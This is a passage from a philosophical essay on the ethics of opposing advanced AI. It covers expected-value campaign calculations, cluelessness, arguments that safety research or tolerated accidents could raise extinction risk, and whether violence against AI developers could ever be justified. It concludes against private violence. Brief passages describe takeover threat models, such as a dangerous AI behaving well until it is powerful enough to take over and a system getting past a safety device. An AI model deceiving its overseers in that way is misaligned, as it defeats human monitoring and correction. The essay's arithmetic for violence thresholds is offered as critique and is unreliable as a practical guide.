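The campaign has a 97 per cent chance of neither succeeding nor backfiring, in which case its supporters will have used 5 units without achieving anything. If actual consequences decide what is right, the campaign will probably turn out to be wrong. But its expected value is positive, so a consequentialist who judges actions by their expected consequences has a reason to prefer it to doing nothing.

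Now suppose the chance of a backfire is 4 per cent instead of 1:

0.02 × 1,000 + 0.04 × (−500) − 5 = 20 − 20 − 5 = −5

The campaign is now worse than doing nothing. But its chance of failing to get a treaty is 98 per cent in both versions, so that chance can't explain why only one version is worth trying. Even for a consequentialist, a high chance of failure doesn't show that an action is wrong. One also has to know how much success would be worth, what people would have to give up to make the attempt, and how likely the attempt is to do damage.

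If a hundred campaigns, each for a different cause, had the odds in the first calculation, on average two would succeed, one would backfire and 97 would achieve nothing. The successes would be worth 2,000 in total, the backfire would do 500 in harm and the campaigns would cost 500 to run, leaving a gain of 1,000. A donor who refused to support anything likely to fail would miss that gain. Medical researchers accept similar odds when they test compounds, most of which turn out to be useless.

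Averages over a hundred campaigns are relevant even though there is only one world to save from superintelligence, just as averages give Jill good advice even though she treats John only once. Expected value reasoning is harder to defend when probabilities are extremely small. Anyone can claim that a bizarre scheme has one chance in a trillion of doing unlimited good, and if only expected value counts, a large enough prize would justify almost any scheme. Many philosophers regard this as a defect. But a 2 per cent chance is not that small, since people buy insurance against less likely events.

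In the example, the campaign stops being worthwhile once the chance of a backfire passes 3 per cent. Experiments on how protests affect opinion can't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one, so the figures for a real campaign would be largely guesswork. People who agree on every moral question could therefore still disagree about whether to run it.

The crusade against computing comes out much worse than the treaty campaign. If the extinction case is correct and nothing less would prevent superintelligence, even a one-in-a-million chance of winning would save 8,000 lives on average. But hospitals, power grids and food deliveries depend on computers, so a serious attempt to destroy them could easily kill more people than that long before it won or lost. This is a good consequentialist argument against the crusade, but it relies on the expected damage, so it would not apply to a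 harmless petition against computing that was just as certain to fail.

### What "not moral" means to a consequentialist

The calculations compare the campaign with doing nothing, but its organisers have other options. Suppose they could instead campaign for better monitoring of AI chips, with an expected value of +30 (also an invented figure). Whether they may still choose the treaty campaign, at +10, depends on which kind of consequentialism is correct.

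According to maximising consequentialism, which Moore and many others accepted, an action is right only if no alternative is better. On this view, the treaty campaign is wrong, even though it can be expected to improve the world.

Maximising consequentialists also have to reject premise 5, because it is too strict in other cases. If a patient has a cold that will clear up on its own, and every available drug has side effects, the doctor should prescribe nothing. That is the best option and therefore right, but it doesn't improve on doing nothing. The effectiveness test implies that it isn't moral, and since the drugs are worse, the doctor has no moral option. A maximiser therefore has to replace the test with the principle that an action is wrong if something better was available.

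Satisficing consequentialism, which Michael Slote proposed in the 1980s, requires only that an action be good enough. If the standard is +8, the organisers may run either campaign. Premise 5 resembles a satisficing view with a standard so low that anything better than doing nothing is good enough. Satisficing is less demanding than maximising, but it can permit strange behaviour. Suppose the monitoring campaign is already under way, and one of its members sabotages it for no reason, reducing its value from +30 to +10. The result is still above the standard, yet wasting 20 units of good seems plainly wrong. Defenders can answer that people may settle for less only when doing better would require a sacrifice. This is sensible, but it means that consequences above the standard still matter.

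Alastair Norcross argues that consequentialists should not draw a line between right and wrong. On his scalar view, actions are simply better or worse than the alternatives, by larger or smaller amounts. If morality required people to give away 10 per cent of their income, someone who raised her donations from 9 per cent to 10 would cross from wrong to right, while someone who went from 10 to 11 would not, even though both increases would help others about equally. Norcross thinks nothing in the consequences could justify giving the first increase so much more importance.

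| View | Verdict on the treaty campaign (+10) when the monitoring campaign (+30) is available |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness test, in expected terms | Passes, though passing doesn't show that it is right |
| Maximising | Wrong |
| Satisficing, with a standard of +8 | Permitted |
| Scalar | Better than nothing by 10, worse than the monitoring campaign by 20 |

Many people find the scalar view unsatisfying because they want to say that murder is wrong, not just much worse than leaving someone alone. Norcross can reply that calling murder wrong is usually useful, and that criticising someone is itself an action with consequences. Publicly blaming everyone whose campaign fails, for example, might discourage someone whose campaign would have succeeded.

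The conclusion of the objection from failure is that a crusade against computing is "not moral". Consequentialists of all these kinds can agree if this means that the crusade is worse than other things its supporters could do, and the expected damage is enough to show that it is. But none of them has to accept that the crusade is wrong because it would leave the world no better. By that reasoning, a doctor who sends a patient with a cold home to bed would also be acting wrongly.

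### Effects nobody can foresee

All these views assume that we know something about an action's consequences. James Lenman, in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), argued that we know almost nothing about them. He imagined a bandit named Richard in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Some hundred generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Sparing her looked like a decent act, but it had horrific consequences.

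Less dramatic actions have the same problem. A conversation that sends someone home ten minutes late may change which sperm fertilizes an egg, and therefore which child is born. That child will affect other people, including which children they have. Smart had compared the remote effects of an action to ripples on a pond, which soon become too small to matter. If Lenman is right, the effects on who is born grow instead, and the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

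A consequentialist can reply that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Richard had no evidence that Angie was more likely than any other villager to be the ancestor of a tyrant, and she was just as likely to be the ancestor of someone who would stop one. If the good and bad possibilities are equally likely as far as anyone can tell, they add nothing to the expected value. Lenman wasn't satisfied with this, because having no idea of the odds is different from knowing that they are even. For example, you can't conclude that a coin is fair just because you don't know whether it is weighted.

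In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves defended the reply for only some cases. When you help an elderly person across the road, any story in which the delay leads to a disaster has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping leads to one. In such cases, which Greaves called simple cluelessness, you have no reason to favour either story, so you can ignore both.

She thought complex cluelessness was more serious. It arises when we have reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good, and other reasons to expect them to be bad, but don't know how to weigh those reasons against each other. For example, donating to a charity that distributes mosquito nets saves children from malaria. It may also change the size of the population and the way governments provide health care, and people can argue about whether those changes are good. The arguments on each side are different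 in kind, so we can't pair them off like the stories about crossing the road.

One reply is to make your best estimate anyway and act on it. This gives an answer, but the answer may depend on what you happened to read most recently. Another is to admit that the evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the evidence about the treaty campaign allows any chance of a backfire from 1 to 4 per cent, its expected value could be anywhere from +10 to −5, so nobody can say whether it is better than doing nothing. One reasonable rule is that both options are permissible when neither is better across the whole range. Under that rule, joining the campaign would be permissible but not required.

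Defenders of consequentialism also point out that other moral theories face this problem, because almost everyone thinks that consequences matter to some extent. That is true, but other theories also recognize reasons to act that don't depend on long-term effects. A doctor who has promised to look after a patient can act on that promise without knowing who the patient's great-grandchildren will be. The effectiveness test doesn't allow this, because it counts an act as moral only if it improves the world. Cluelessness doesn't justify staying at home, though, since the effects of that are just as hard to foresee.

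### Could AI safety work make things worse?

Some philosophers have argued that research to make AI safer might do more harm than good, even though it seems the AI work most certain to pass the effectiveness test. In their 2024 paper *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask us to imagine watching a rock climber who is bound to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. They argue that you should refuse, because with the chalk she will climb higher and then fall from a height that could kill her instead of one that would break a few bones.

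They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises. First, a serious failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be. Third, safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, if you expect things to go worse if you do something than if you don't, you shouldn't do it. It follows that we should not make AI safer.

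They call the last premise "Common decency". It is close to the version of the effectiveness test that judges actions by their expected effects, but it is easier to accept because it forbids only what we expect to make things worse. Spending an afternoon in the garden, for example, wouldn't violate it. They acknowledge that some philosophers would make an exception for promises, but think it "a bit desperate" to rely on that exception to escape their conclusion.

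The other premises are more doubtful. An optimist can hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, so that no serious failure happens. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, while a sufficiently powerful AI would require almost perfect protection. They also consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be larger, because the terrorist will start with the town, but you should obviously still save the village. Refusing to prevent a small disaster makes sense only if that disaster would help prevent a bigger one.

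The climber is also a poor comparison for much of what AI's critics want. A reader who shared *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, after only skimming it, objected that the main safety measure being proposed is a pause or a halt. That is more like asking the climber to come down than handing her chalk. The argument applies better to techniques that make an AI system reliable enough to sell, since the sales help fund a more powerful one.

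In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested that a small disaster might help by leading humanity to ban dangerous AI research. They think an accident is one of the likelier ways for a ban to come about. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Safety research may therefore have a "hidden opportunity cost", because it lowers the chance of a ban. They didn't conclude that we should let any particular accident happen. Preventing one might hardly change the chance of a ban, and it would certainly spare the victims.

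A rough calculation shows why this loss is so hard to estimate. Suppose that preventing an accident would save 10,000 lives, and that about eight billion lives depend on whether humanity survives AI. Ten thousand is one 800,000th of eight billion, so if the accident would raise the chance of survival by more than one in 800,000, preventing it would lead to more deaths on average. No forecaster can detect so small a change. The accident might also lower the chance of survival, for example if frightened governments took over the AI companies and raced each other in secret. The lives that the safety device would save are easy to count, but the accident's effect on humanity's survival could matter more, in either direction, and nobody can measure it.

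Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, replied that using accidents in this way might be impermissible, because it would expose people to serious harm for a ban that might never come or might not be needed. They also doubted that it would work. AI companies could describe a small accident as a technical fault they had fixed, and a huge one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, so there would be no warning.

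Sterri and Skjelbred proposed using unemployment to build support for an international ban. If AI rapidly replaced large numbers of workers, trade unions and small businesses might unite behind one. In the short run, this strategy could mean supporting faster automation and opposing policies that would cushion its effects, such as a universal basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred admitted that this was "ethically dubious" and listed ways it could make a catastrophe more likely rather than prevent one, including authoritarian government, a greater risk of war and more skilled people willing to commit atrocities. One group would also have to speed up automation while another organised workers against it, and the plan might collapse if the public found out.

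In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne said they had never supported causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They wanted people to work hard for a ban once an accident had happened. This removes much, but not all, of the ethical objection. Their original paper suggested that people who take this approach may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards over licensing AI systems in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents. Choosing a rule partly because it will prevent fewer accidents is at least very close to allowing them.

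They were also sceptical that unemployment would lead to a ban. They noted that the Luddites, who fought textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed, and the best counterexample they offered was New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in one country also have little influence on AI policy in another. Fast automation might increase support for a ban, but it would also make the economy more dependent on AI, which would make a ban harder to carry out. They were "unsure how to weigh" these two effects.

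Greaves's description of complex cluelessness fits this dispute well. Each side has a plausible account of how a policy would help and how it would backfire, and no current evidence shows which effect is larger. If only actions that improve the world are moral, we don't know whether it would be moral to install a device that stops an AI system from destroying a city. Most people would be far more confident that installing the device was right than that it would improve the world in the long run.

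## If an action would work, is that enough to make it right?

It is easier to condemn a drastic act when nobody knows whether it would help. In April 2026, shortly after Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that private violence would not prevent extinction, some people asked him whether he meant that terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. In one exchange on Twitter, he replied that he hadn't said that and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

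The question was fair. His argument from futility doesn't answer it, and neither does the effectiveness test, which makes improvement necessary but not sufficient.

### An unsettling answer

If you asked a babysitter whether she would ever hit your child and she answered that bruises are hard to hide, you would look for another babysitter. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she would hit the child if she could get away with it.

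One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought it had troubled people in much this way. Most of them expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong. When someone gives a long argument about consequences instead, they notice that he has set aside the moral rules they share, and they can't tell what else he might talk himself into. The reader wasn't sure that "evil" was a clear idea. He guessed, without much confidence, that ordinary morality still applies in extreme situations because people need to trust each other even at the end of the world, and perhaps most of all then.

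Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, offered a simpler explanation in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). He thinks people dwell on "it won't work" because nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral, so only its futility needs explaining. He was scathing about critics who infer that anyone who calls violence ineffective would commit it if it worked. That inference is weak, because a doctor can tell a patient that a stolen drug won't help him without approving of theft.

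Mowshowitz condemned the attacks on Altman as immoral, illegal and ineffective, and wrote that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". That answers the question people had put to Yudkowsky. *taking political violence seriously*, the essay that reported the friend's argument for violence, objected to Mowshowitz's "no exceptions" because the law itself rests on force. Mowshowitz does exempt the force a state needs to enforce its laws, so this objection mostly doesn't apply to him, although a rule with no other exceptions would also condemn the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. The essay's better objection was that the condemnation gives someone who believes violence could work no reason to change his mind. Mowshowitz says effective violence would be wrong but doesn't say why, and philosophers who agree with him give very different reasons.

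### Doubting your own judgement

An act consequentialist judges each act by its own consequences. If an attack would save everyone, and nothing gentler would, she has to call it right. This is less callous than it sounds, because the victim would otherwise die along with everyone else. Rawling's *Deontology* describes the reasoning behind such verdicts: killing innocent people is bad, so there should be as little of it as possible, and you may have to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop others from killing many more.

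Act consequentialists rarely recommend such things in practice, because they doubt that anyone can tell when they are justified. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky suggests an evolutionary reason for this doubt, which is that people evolved to believe they are seizing power for the good of the tribe and then to use it for themselves. Since we run on "corrupted hardware", our feeling that a drastic act is righteous is poor evidence that it would help anyone. He therefore recommends rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He warns against softening "for the good of the tribe" to "when it seems good for the tribe", because people will answer that in their case it really is good.

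Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence can be. Suppose 100,000 people consider killing someone for the greater good, and it really would be best in 100 of these cases. Of the 100 people in those cases, 90 recognise this. Of the other 99,900, 5 per cent, or 4,995 people, wrongly reach the same conclusion. The chance that a convinced person is right is then

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 0.018

That is less than 2 per cent, although each of them is good at telling the two kinds of case apart. The eight billion lives at stake count against acting on that chance as well as for it, because some of the mistaken killings would wreck negotiations or drive research into secrecy, and so make extinction more likely.

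Philosophers often remove the doubt by stipulation. In one familiar example, a train is about to kill five people, and you know for certain that you can save them only by pushing somebody in front of it. Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human being can have the certainty this example assumes. He then calls his own reply a dodge, since the world is unkind enough to force such choices on people. He doesn't believe that the rule against killing is right in itself, and he thinks that an AI with well-calibrated judgement, and no tendency to let power corrupt it, could rightly push one person to save five. (He had in mind a carefully designed AI. Today's systems learn from human writing, and might learn human failings from it too.)

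He imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

Yudkowsky's objection to terrorism is therefore conditional. He says humans shouldn't commit it because they can't trust their own judgement that it would do good. If someone could trust that judgement, the 2008 essay would give them little other reason to refuse. This will disappoint anyone who thinks burning down a family's house is wrong mainly because it harms the family.

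### Rules that others can rely on

One reader of the 2008 essay commented that R. M. Hare and other philosophers had already discussed this idea at length. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias in his own favour, who could work out the best act on every occasion. Humans can't, so Hare thought we should usually follow firm rules, such as not killing and keeping promises. We choose these rules in calmer moments by asking which would do the most good if people like us absorbed them. The rules have to become second nature, because someone who reopens the question under pressure will usually find an excuse.

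For Hare, the best act is still the right one, and rules are our most reliable way of finding it. Brad Hooker gives rules a larger role in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected consequences if the overwhelming majority of each new generation, say 90 per cent, accepted it. On this view, called rule consequentialism, an attack can be wrong even if it would do good.

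The best code would forbid private killing for the greater good. Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, points out that every political leader has some armed opponent who thinks the leader's policies are disastrous. If all such people felt free to act, leaders would face constant assassination attempts, and the country would either fall apart or turn into a police state. He argues that even a brilliant forecaster who can see that one assassination would turn out well should hold back, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are.

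Some people on each side of the AI debate believe they are trying to save lives. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster progress have threatened or called for violence against AI's critics, reasoning that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer. A rule that allowed the critics to kill to save lives would allow these supporters to do the same.

*Terrorism is bad actually* defends the rule against violence by pointing to what it has already achieved. Because the state doesn't let people settle disputes by force, someone too weak to win a fight can sue a large corporation and have a good chance of winning if the truth is on their side. Everyone thinks their own cause is the most important, and if everyone fought for it, this protection would disappear. One reader replied that if AI is about to kill everyone and international cooperation is hopeless, it is too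 late to worry about democratic institutions, and violence might at least buy a month or two of normal life. But a wave of bombings would itself disrupt normal life. If cooperation isn't hopeless, it depends on rival governments trusting each other, which makes it a bad time to abandon the rules that make people trustworthy.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't always produce sensible rules. Scott Alexander notes that there would be no more wars if every country abolished its army, but it would be disastrous for Ukraine to do it alone. He considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works, but that would let him spread misinformation on his blog, since plenty of other people online already do. He settles on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that people who follow it lose to those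 who don't. He admits he can't say how badly they must be losing before the exception applies.

Hooker's theory accounts for Ukraine more easily. A code that a tenth of people reject needs rules for dealing with aggressors, and those rules can permit an army without permitting revenge killings. Scott Alexander similarly thinks the recent attempts to assassinate President Trump don't make it acceptable for Republicans to assassinate anyone.

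### When breaking the rule is known to be best

Smart, the utilitarian who imagined a man rescuing Hitler, accused people who defend rules by their results of "rule worship". If a rule exists because it does good, and you know that breaking it this time would do more good, keeping it looks like superstition. If rule consequentialists wrote an exception for such cases into the rule, so that it forbade killing unless killing would have the best consequences, they would recommend exactly what act consequentialists do and would have no need of rules.

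Hooker answers that we should judge a code by what happens when people accept it, including all the people who apply it badly. You can't confide in a doctor who keeps secrets except when she thinks telling would do more good, even if she is usually right. She loses her patients' trust even on the thousands of occasions when she doesn't use that exception. A commenter on *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a response to Scott Alexander, added that a rule has to apply even when the person following it believes it gives the wrong answer, because otherwise it would never change what anyone does.

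This is a good reply to someone who only thinks he knows that breaking the rule would be best. It works less well if we stipulate that he does know, that nobody will ever find out, and that everyone will die if he refuses to break it. Hooker's own code would permit breaking the rule in this case, because it includes a requirement to prevent disasters that overrides the other rules when the stakes are high enough. Hooker needs this requirement because it would be absurd to let the world end to keep a promise.

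The arguments for the other rules also support keeping the disaster rule narrow. Billions of people can't each have the authority to declare a disaster, so the best code would presumably require a danger that others can see too. That would include a sinking ferry but not one man's forecast about superintelligence.

Hare would say that the archangel should break the rule. A human who broke it and turned out to be right would have done the right thing, though others would have good reason to watch him closely afterwards. Hare also thought that our horror at such examples is weak evidence against his theory, because we learned our moral reactions in a world where such cases hardly ever happen. So both philosophers abandon the rule in the imaginary case and keep it in nearly all real ones. That is good enough if rules exist only for their results, but not if the victim has a complaint that doesn't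 depend on results.

### People are not tools

Deontologists think the victim does have one. Deontology takes its name from the Greek word for duty. Deontologists disagree with consequentialists about what we ought to do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). Immanuel Kant, the most famous deontologist, wrote in 1785 that we must never treat people merely as means.

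The word "merely" matters because people can agree to be used as a means. You use a plumber as a means to a working tap, but she has agreed to the job and could have refused it. Someone who sets fire to an executive's home to frighten other executives uses the family's terror to send a message, and the family has agreed to nothing. Premise 11, that violence scares people into stopping, relies on this effect. For a Kantian, success doesn't excuse the plan, because it succeeds only by using the family in this way.

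Robert Nozick made a related argument about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When one person loses her life to save five, the benefit goes to other people, and no larger being exists whose gain makes up for her loss. Nozick concluded that rights limit what we may do to someone, whatever good it would do for others.

These constraints can be very strict. Many deontologists hold that in Rawling's example you must not kill the innocent person, even though other people will then kill many more. That seems odd, since anyone who thinks killing the innocent is terrible might be expected to want less of it. Frances Kamm replies that if anyone could permissibly kill you whenever that would save more people, everyone would have a lower moral status. This includes the people saved by the killing, since others could permissibly kill them for the same reason.

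Self-defence does not justify attacking an engineer who builds superintelligence. A defender of violence might say that she is the threat, so attacking her doesn't use her as a means, and most deontologists do allow force against an attacker. But self-defence requires that her act be about to kill and that there be no less harmful way to stop it. Thousands of people work on AI, many of them think they are doing good, and stopping any one of them would not stop the work. People can still ask legislators to ban it. The argument also gives no reason to attack the engineer's children, since nobody claims they are threats.

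A constraint against killing can't cover everything that might cause a death, or nobody could drive a car. Yudkowsky notes that every legal system accepts the risk of jailing some innocent people to jail the guilty. *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* argues that people who say "do not kill" usually mean "do not murder", which requires intent. A guest who smashes your glass on purpose has broken a rule, but one who drops it by accident hasn't. An attacker who believes he is saving the world still breaks the rule if he intends to kill, even if he doesn't think his act is forbidden.

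If these constraints are absolute, they can require things that are very hard to accept. Suppose killing one person were the only way to prevent human extinction. If you refused, that person would die along with everyone else. Many deontologists therefore think constraints have limits.

### How bad do things have to be?

Threshold deontologists believe that moral constraints hold until the stakes pass some very high level. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, for instance, thinks that torturing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do more good than harm, but that it could be justified to prevent a sufficiently terrible catastrophe. The philosopher Tyler Cook defends such views against Saul Smilansky, arguing that they are still properly deontological. That seems right, because almost every real decision falls below the threshold, where Moore and a consequentialist disagree about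 many cases.

In "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000), the philosopher Larry Alexander asked where the threshold is. Suppose killing an innocent person is justified to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. With 999 people in danger, you could make the killing permissible by pushing one more person into danger and then saving all 1,000, which can't be right. This problem is harder to explain away than the arbitrariness of the number, which isn't serious because nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a beard either. You could reply that people may not take advantage of dangers they create, but that is another constraint, and presumably it has a threshold too.

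With AI, the catastrophe is also uncertain. *taking political violence seriously* raises the idea that even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction should outweigh the deaths of millions of researchers. This is correct as a comparison of expected deaths, because 1 per cent of eight billion is 80 million. The paper acknowledges an argument for pressing a button that would pause AI indefinitely but kill millions of people, but treats the example as irrelevant because violence on that scale is impractical.

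A threshold that counts expected deaths would hardly restrain anyone. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and let *p* be the amount by which a killing would reduce the probability of extinction. The killing is then permissible if

*p* × 8,000,000,000 ≥ 1,000, or *p* ≥ 1 in 8,000,000

Anyone who fears a virus laboratory, a missile base or a politician can persuade themselves that one death would reduce the risk by that much.

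A more sensible test requires that the catastrophe be very likely without the act and very unlikely with it, though neither has to be certain. A police officer who has seen a man's gun may shoot him if he is probably about to fire into a crowd. By this standard, a 1 per cent risk of extinction falls far short of permitting murder, but it is still a very strong reason for treaties, inspections and pauses, which don't involve killing anyone.

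Yudkowsky thinks the danger is far more likely than that, so by his estimate the first half of the requirement is met, but the second half isn't because he thinks violence wouldn't help. Someone else could be just as sure that both halves are met, and threshold deontologists still have to say whose estimate counts.

### The unilateralist's curse

If everyone may rely on their own estimate, the decision falls to whoever is most wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered situations in which several people could each take an action that would greatly affect the others. They showed that if all of these people want only the common good but each acts on her own judgement, the action will be taken more often than it should.

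Suppose ten people could each carry out a drastic act that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. Each has a 0.9 chance of judging correctly, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With 20 people, the chance that at least one makes a mistake rises to 88 per cent, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. To lower that chance to 10 per cent for ten people, each person's own chance of error would have to fall to about 1 per cent. If the ten agreed to act only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

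These figures depend on people making their mistakes independently. If all ten read the same websites and believe the same bad argument, they may all be wrong. In the extreme case, where they always agree, the chance that somebody acts is only 10 per cent, but a vote gives no protection.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item less. Likewise, a person who finds that thousands of others share his fears about AI but none favours violence should take this as evidence that he is wrong to favour it.

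Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even they concede history doesn't clearly support it. People who acted without their colleagues' approval have exposed crimes and published important discoveries. This is a good objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is weaker when the act is violent, because others can check a whistleblower's documents or correct a mistaken paper, whereas nobody can undo a killing.

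The curse also applies to the people building AI. If ten companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that their superintelligence is safe to build, the chance that at least one builds a dangerous system is again 65 per cent. Anyone who uses this argument to tell a would-be bomber to defer to others should also tell the companies to defer.

### Success in just war theory

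Just war theory is a tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible. Most versions require a war to have a just cause, legitimate authority and a reasonable chance of success, to be a last resort, and to do harm proportionate to the good it can achieve. A war that is very likely to succeed can therefore still be wrong because it lacks a just cause, as when a powerful country invades a weak neighbour for its oil.

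These conditions were written for wars, but they are useful for judging other kinds of force. The table assumes that the extinction case is right and, for the sake of argument, that the firebombing would stop AI.

| Condition | Firebombing an AI executive's home | Airstrike on a data centre that breaks an international ban |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable chance of success | Yes, by assumption | Yes, if the ban holds elsewhere |
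| Proportionality | Yes, by assumption | Depends on the risk of a wider war |
| Last resort | No, while people can still campaign for laws | Only once diplomacy has failed |
| Legitimate authority | No | Stronger if the country had signed the treaty, disputed if it had not |

The firebombing fails the tests of last resort and authority, even on the table's assumption that it would work. The tradition also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, such as the executive and his family.

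Even if every legislature refused to act and an attacker could say he had nothing left to try, he would still lack authority. Many just war theorists accept that authority can exist without a government, because an oppressed people may rebel and a movement can fight on their behalf if it really represents them. But a man who throws a petrol bomb because of something he read about AI represents nobody. The people he claims to defend haven't chosen him, and most of those who share his fears have asked him not to do it.

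Proportionality is the hardest condition for the airstrike to meet. Yudkowsky would want the United States and China to destroy an illegal data centre even in North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons. He doubts that North Korea would use them, because it would expect to be destroyed. Suppose the strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, an expected loss of a million lives. By expected deaths alone, the strike would be proportionate if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who accepts the argument that AI threatens extinction will think that a low threshold, but a government that doubts the argument may not.

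A reasonable chance of success isn't enough to make an action right, and some people doubt that it is even necessary. In April 1943 a few hundred poorly armed Jews in the Warsaw ghetto fought the German troops who had come to send the remaining inhabitants to their deaths. They didn't expect to win, and few expected to live. Hardly anyone thinks they acted wrongly. They would have been right to fight even if nobody had ever heard of them, so a defender of the effectiveness test can't justify their decision only by saying that they improved the world by inspiring others.

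## If one person cannot stop AI, does it matter whether they take part?

Most people who object to advanced AI will never have to decide whether to use force, but they may well have to decide whether to work for an AI company, buy its shares or pay for its chatbot. Refusing attacks nobody, so it needs less justification than a firebomb or an airstrike. But a refusal that changes nothing fails the test of doing what works, so it is fair to ask why anyone should refuse.

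In *A critique of utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a chemist named George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he says that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and that another candidate with no scruples would take the post and pursue the research with much more zeal.

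If only results count, George should probably accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Refusing would leave the world worse than accepting, so under premise 5 it isn't a moral option. But many people think George is allowed to refuse, and some think he should.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The older chemist is appealing to replaceability, the claim that if one person declines to do something, another will do it instead. Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) examines this excuse. Most of us wouldn't accept it from a hired killer or a police torturer, even though somebody else will always take the job. But Glover thought that anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences would find the excuse very hard to refute.

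Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, didn't think it helped to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A full description of what the scientist is doing must include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the weapons job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, there would be no more weapons than if they had all refused. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description changes the answer, but acting on that answer can be disastrous, as it would be for a country that disarmed alone.

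Glover found a better reply in the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the other candidate probably wouldn't have done. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without seeming hypocritical. Someone who accepts the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and may find it hard to stay honest outside work.

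These effects don't always settle the matter. Glover also imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of finding other work. He thought we should accept the excuse if the side effects are too small to outweigh the benefits of taking the job, but added that it might sometimes be better not to publicise this. Pomona College's class notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), explain the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour.

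### Small effects and small chances

An act can also seem pointless because its effect is tiny. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals the lunch of one of its hundred villagers. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes only one bean from every villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as the week before. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

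Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejected this way of dividing credit. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four of them could have done it. Dividing the total credits each person with five lives. By that count, the fifth person should stay with the group instead of leaving to save someone else who needs her, even though the group would save all 25 without her.

Kagan preferred to ask how likely each act is to make a difference. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. If you buy one, there is a 1 in 25 chance that you cause him to order 25 more, so on average your purchase adds one chicken to his orders. The same calculation works with larger numbers. If an AI company bought 1,000 more chips for every 1,000 new subscribers, each subscription would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering that purchase, so on average it would add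 one chip.

Kagan allowed an exception. If you somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, you would know that yours, the 67th, would trigger nothing. A consequentialist would then have no objection to your buying it, at least if your purchase didn't encourage anyone else.

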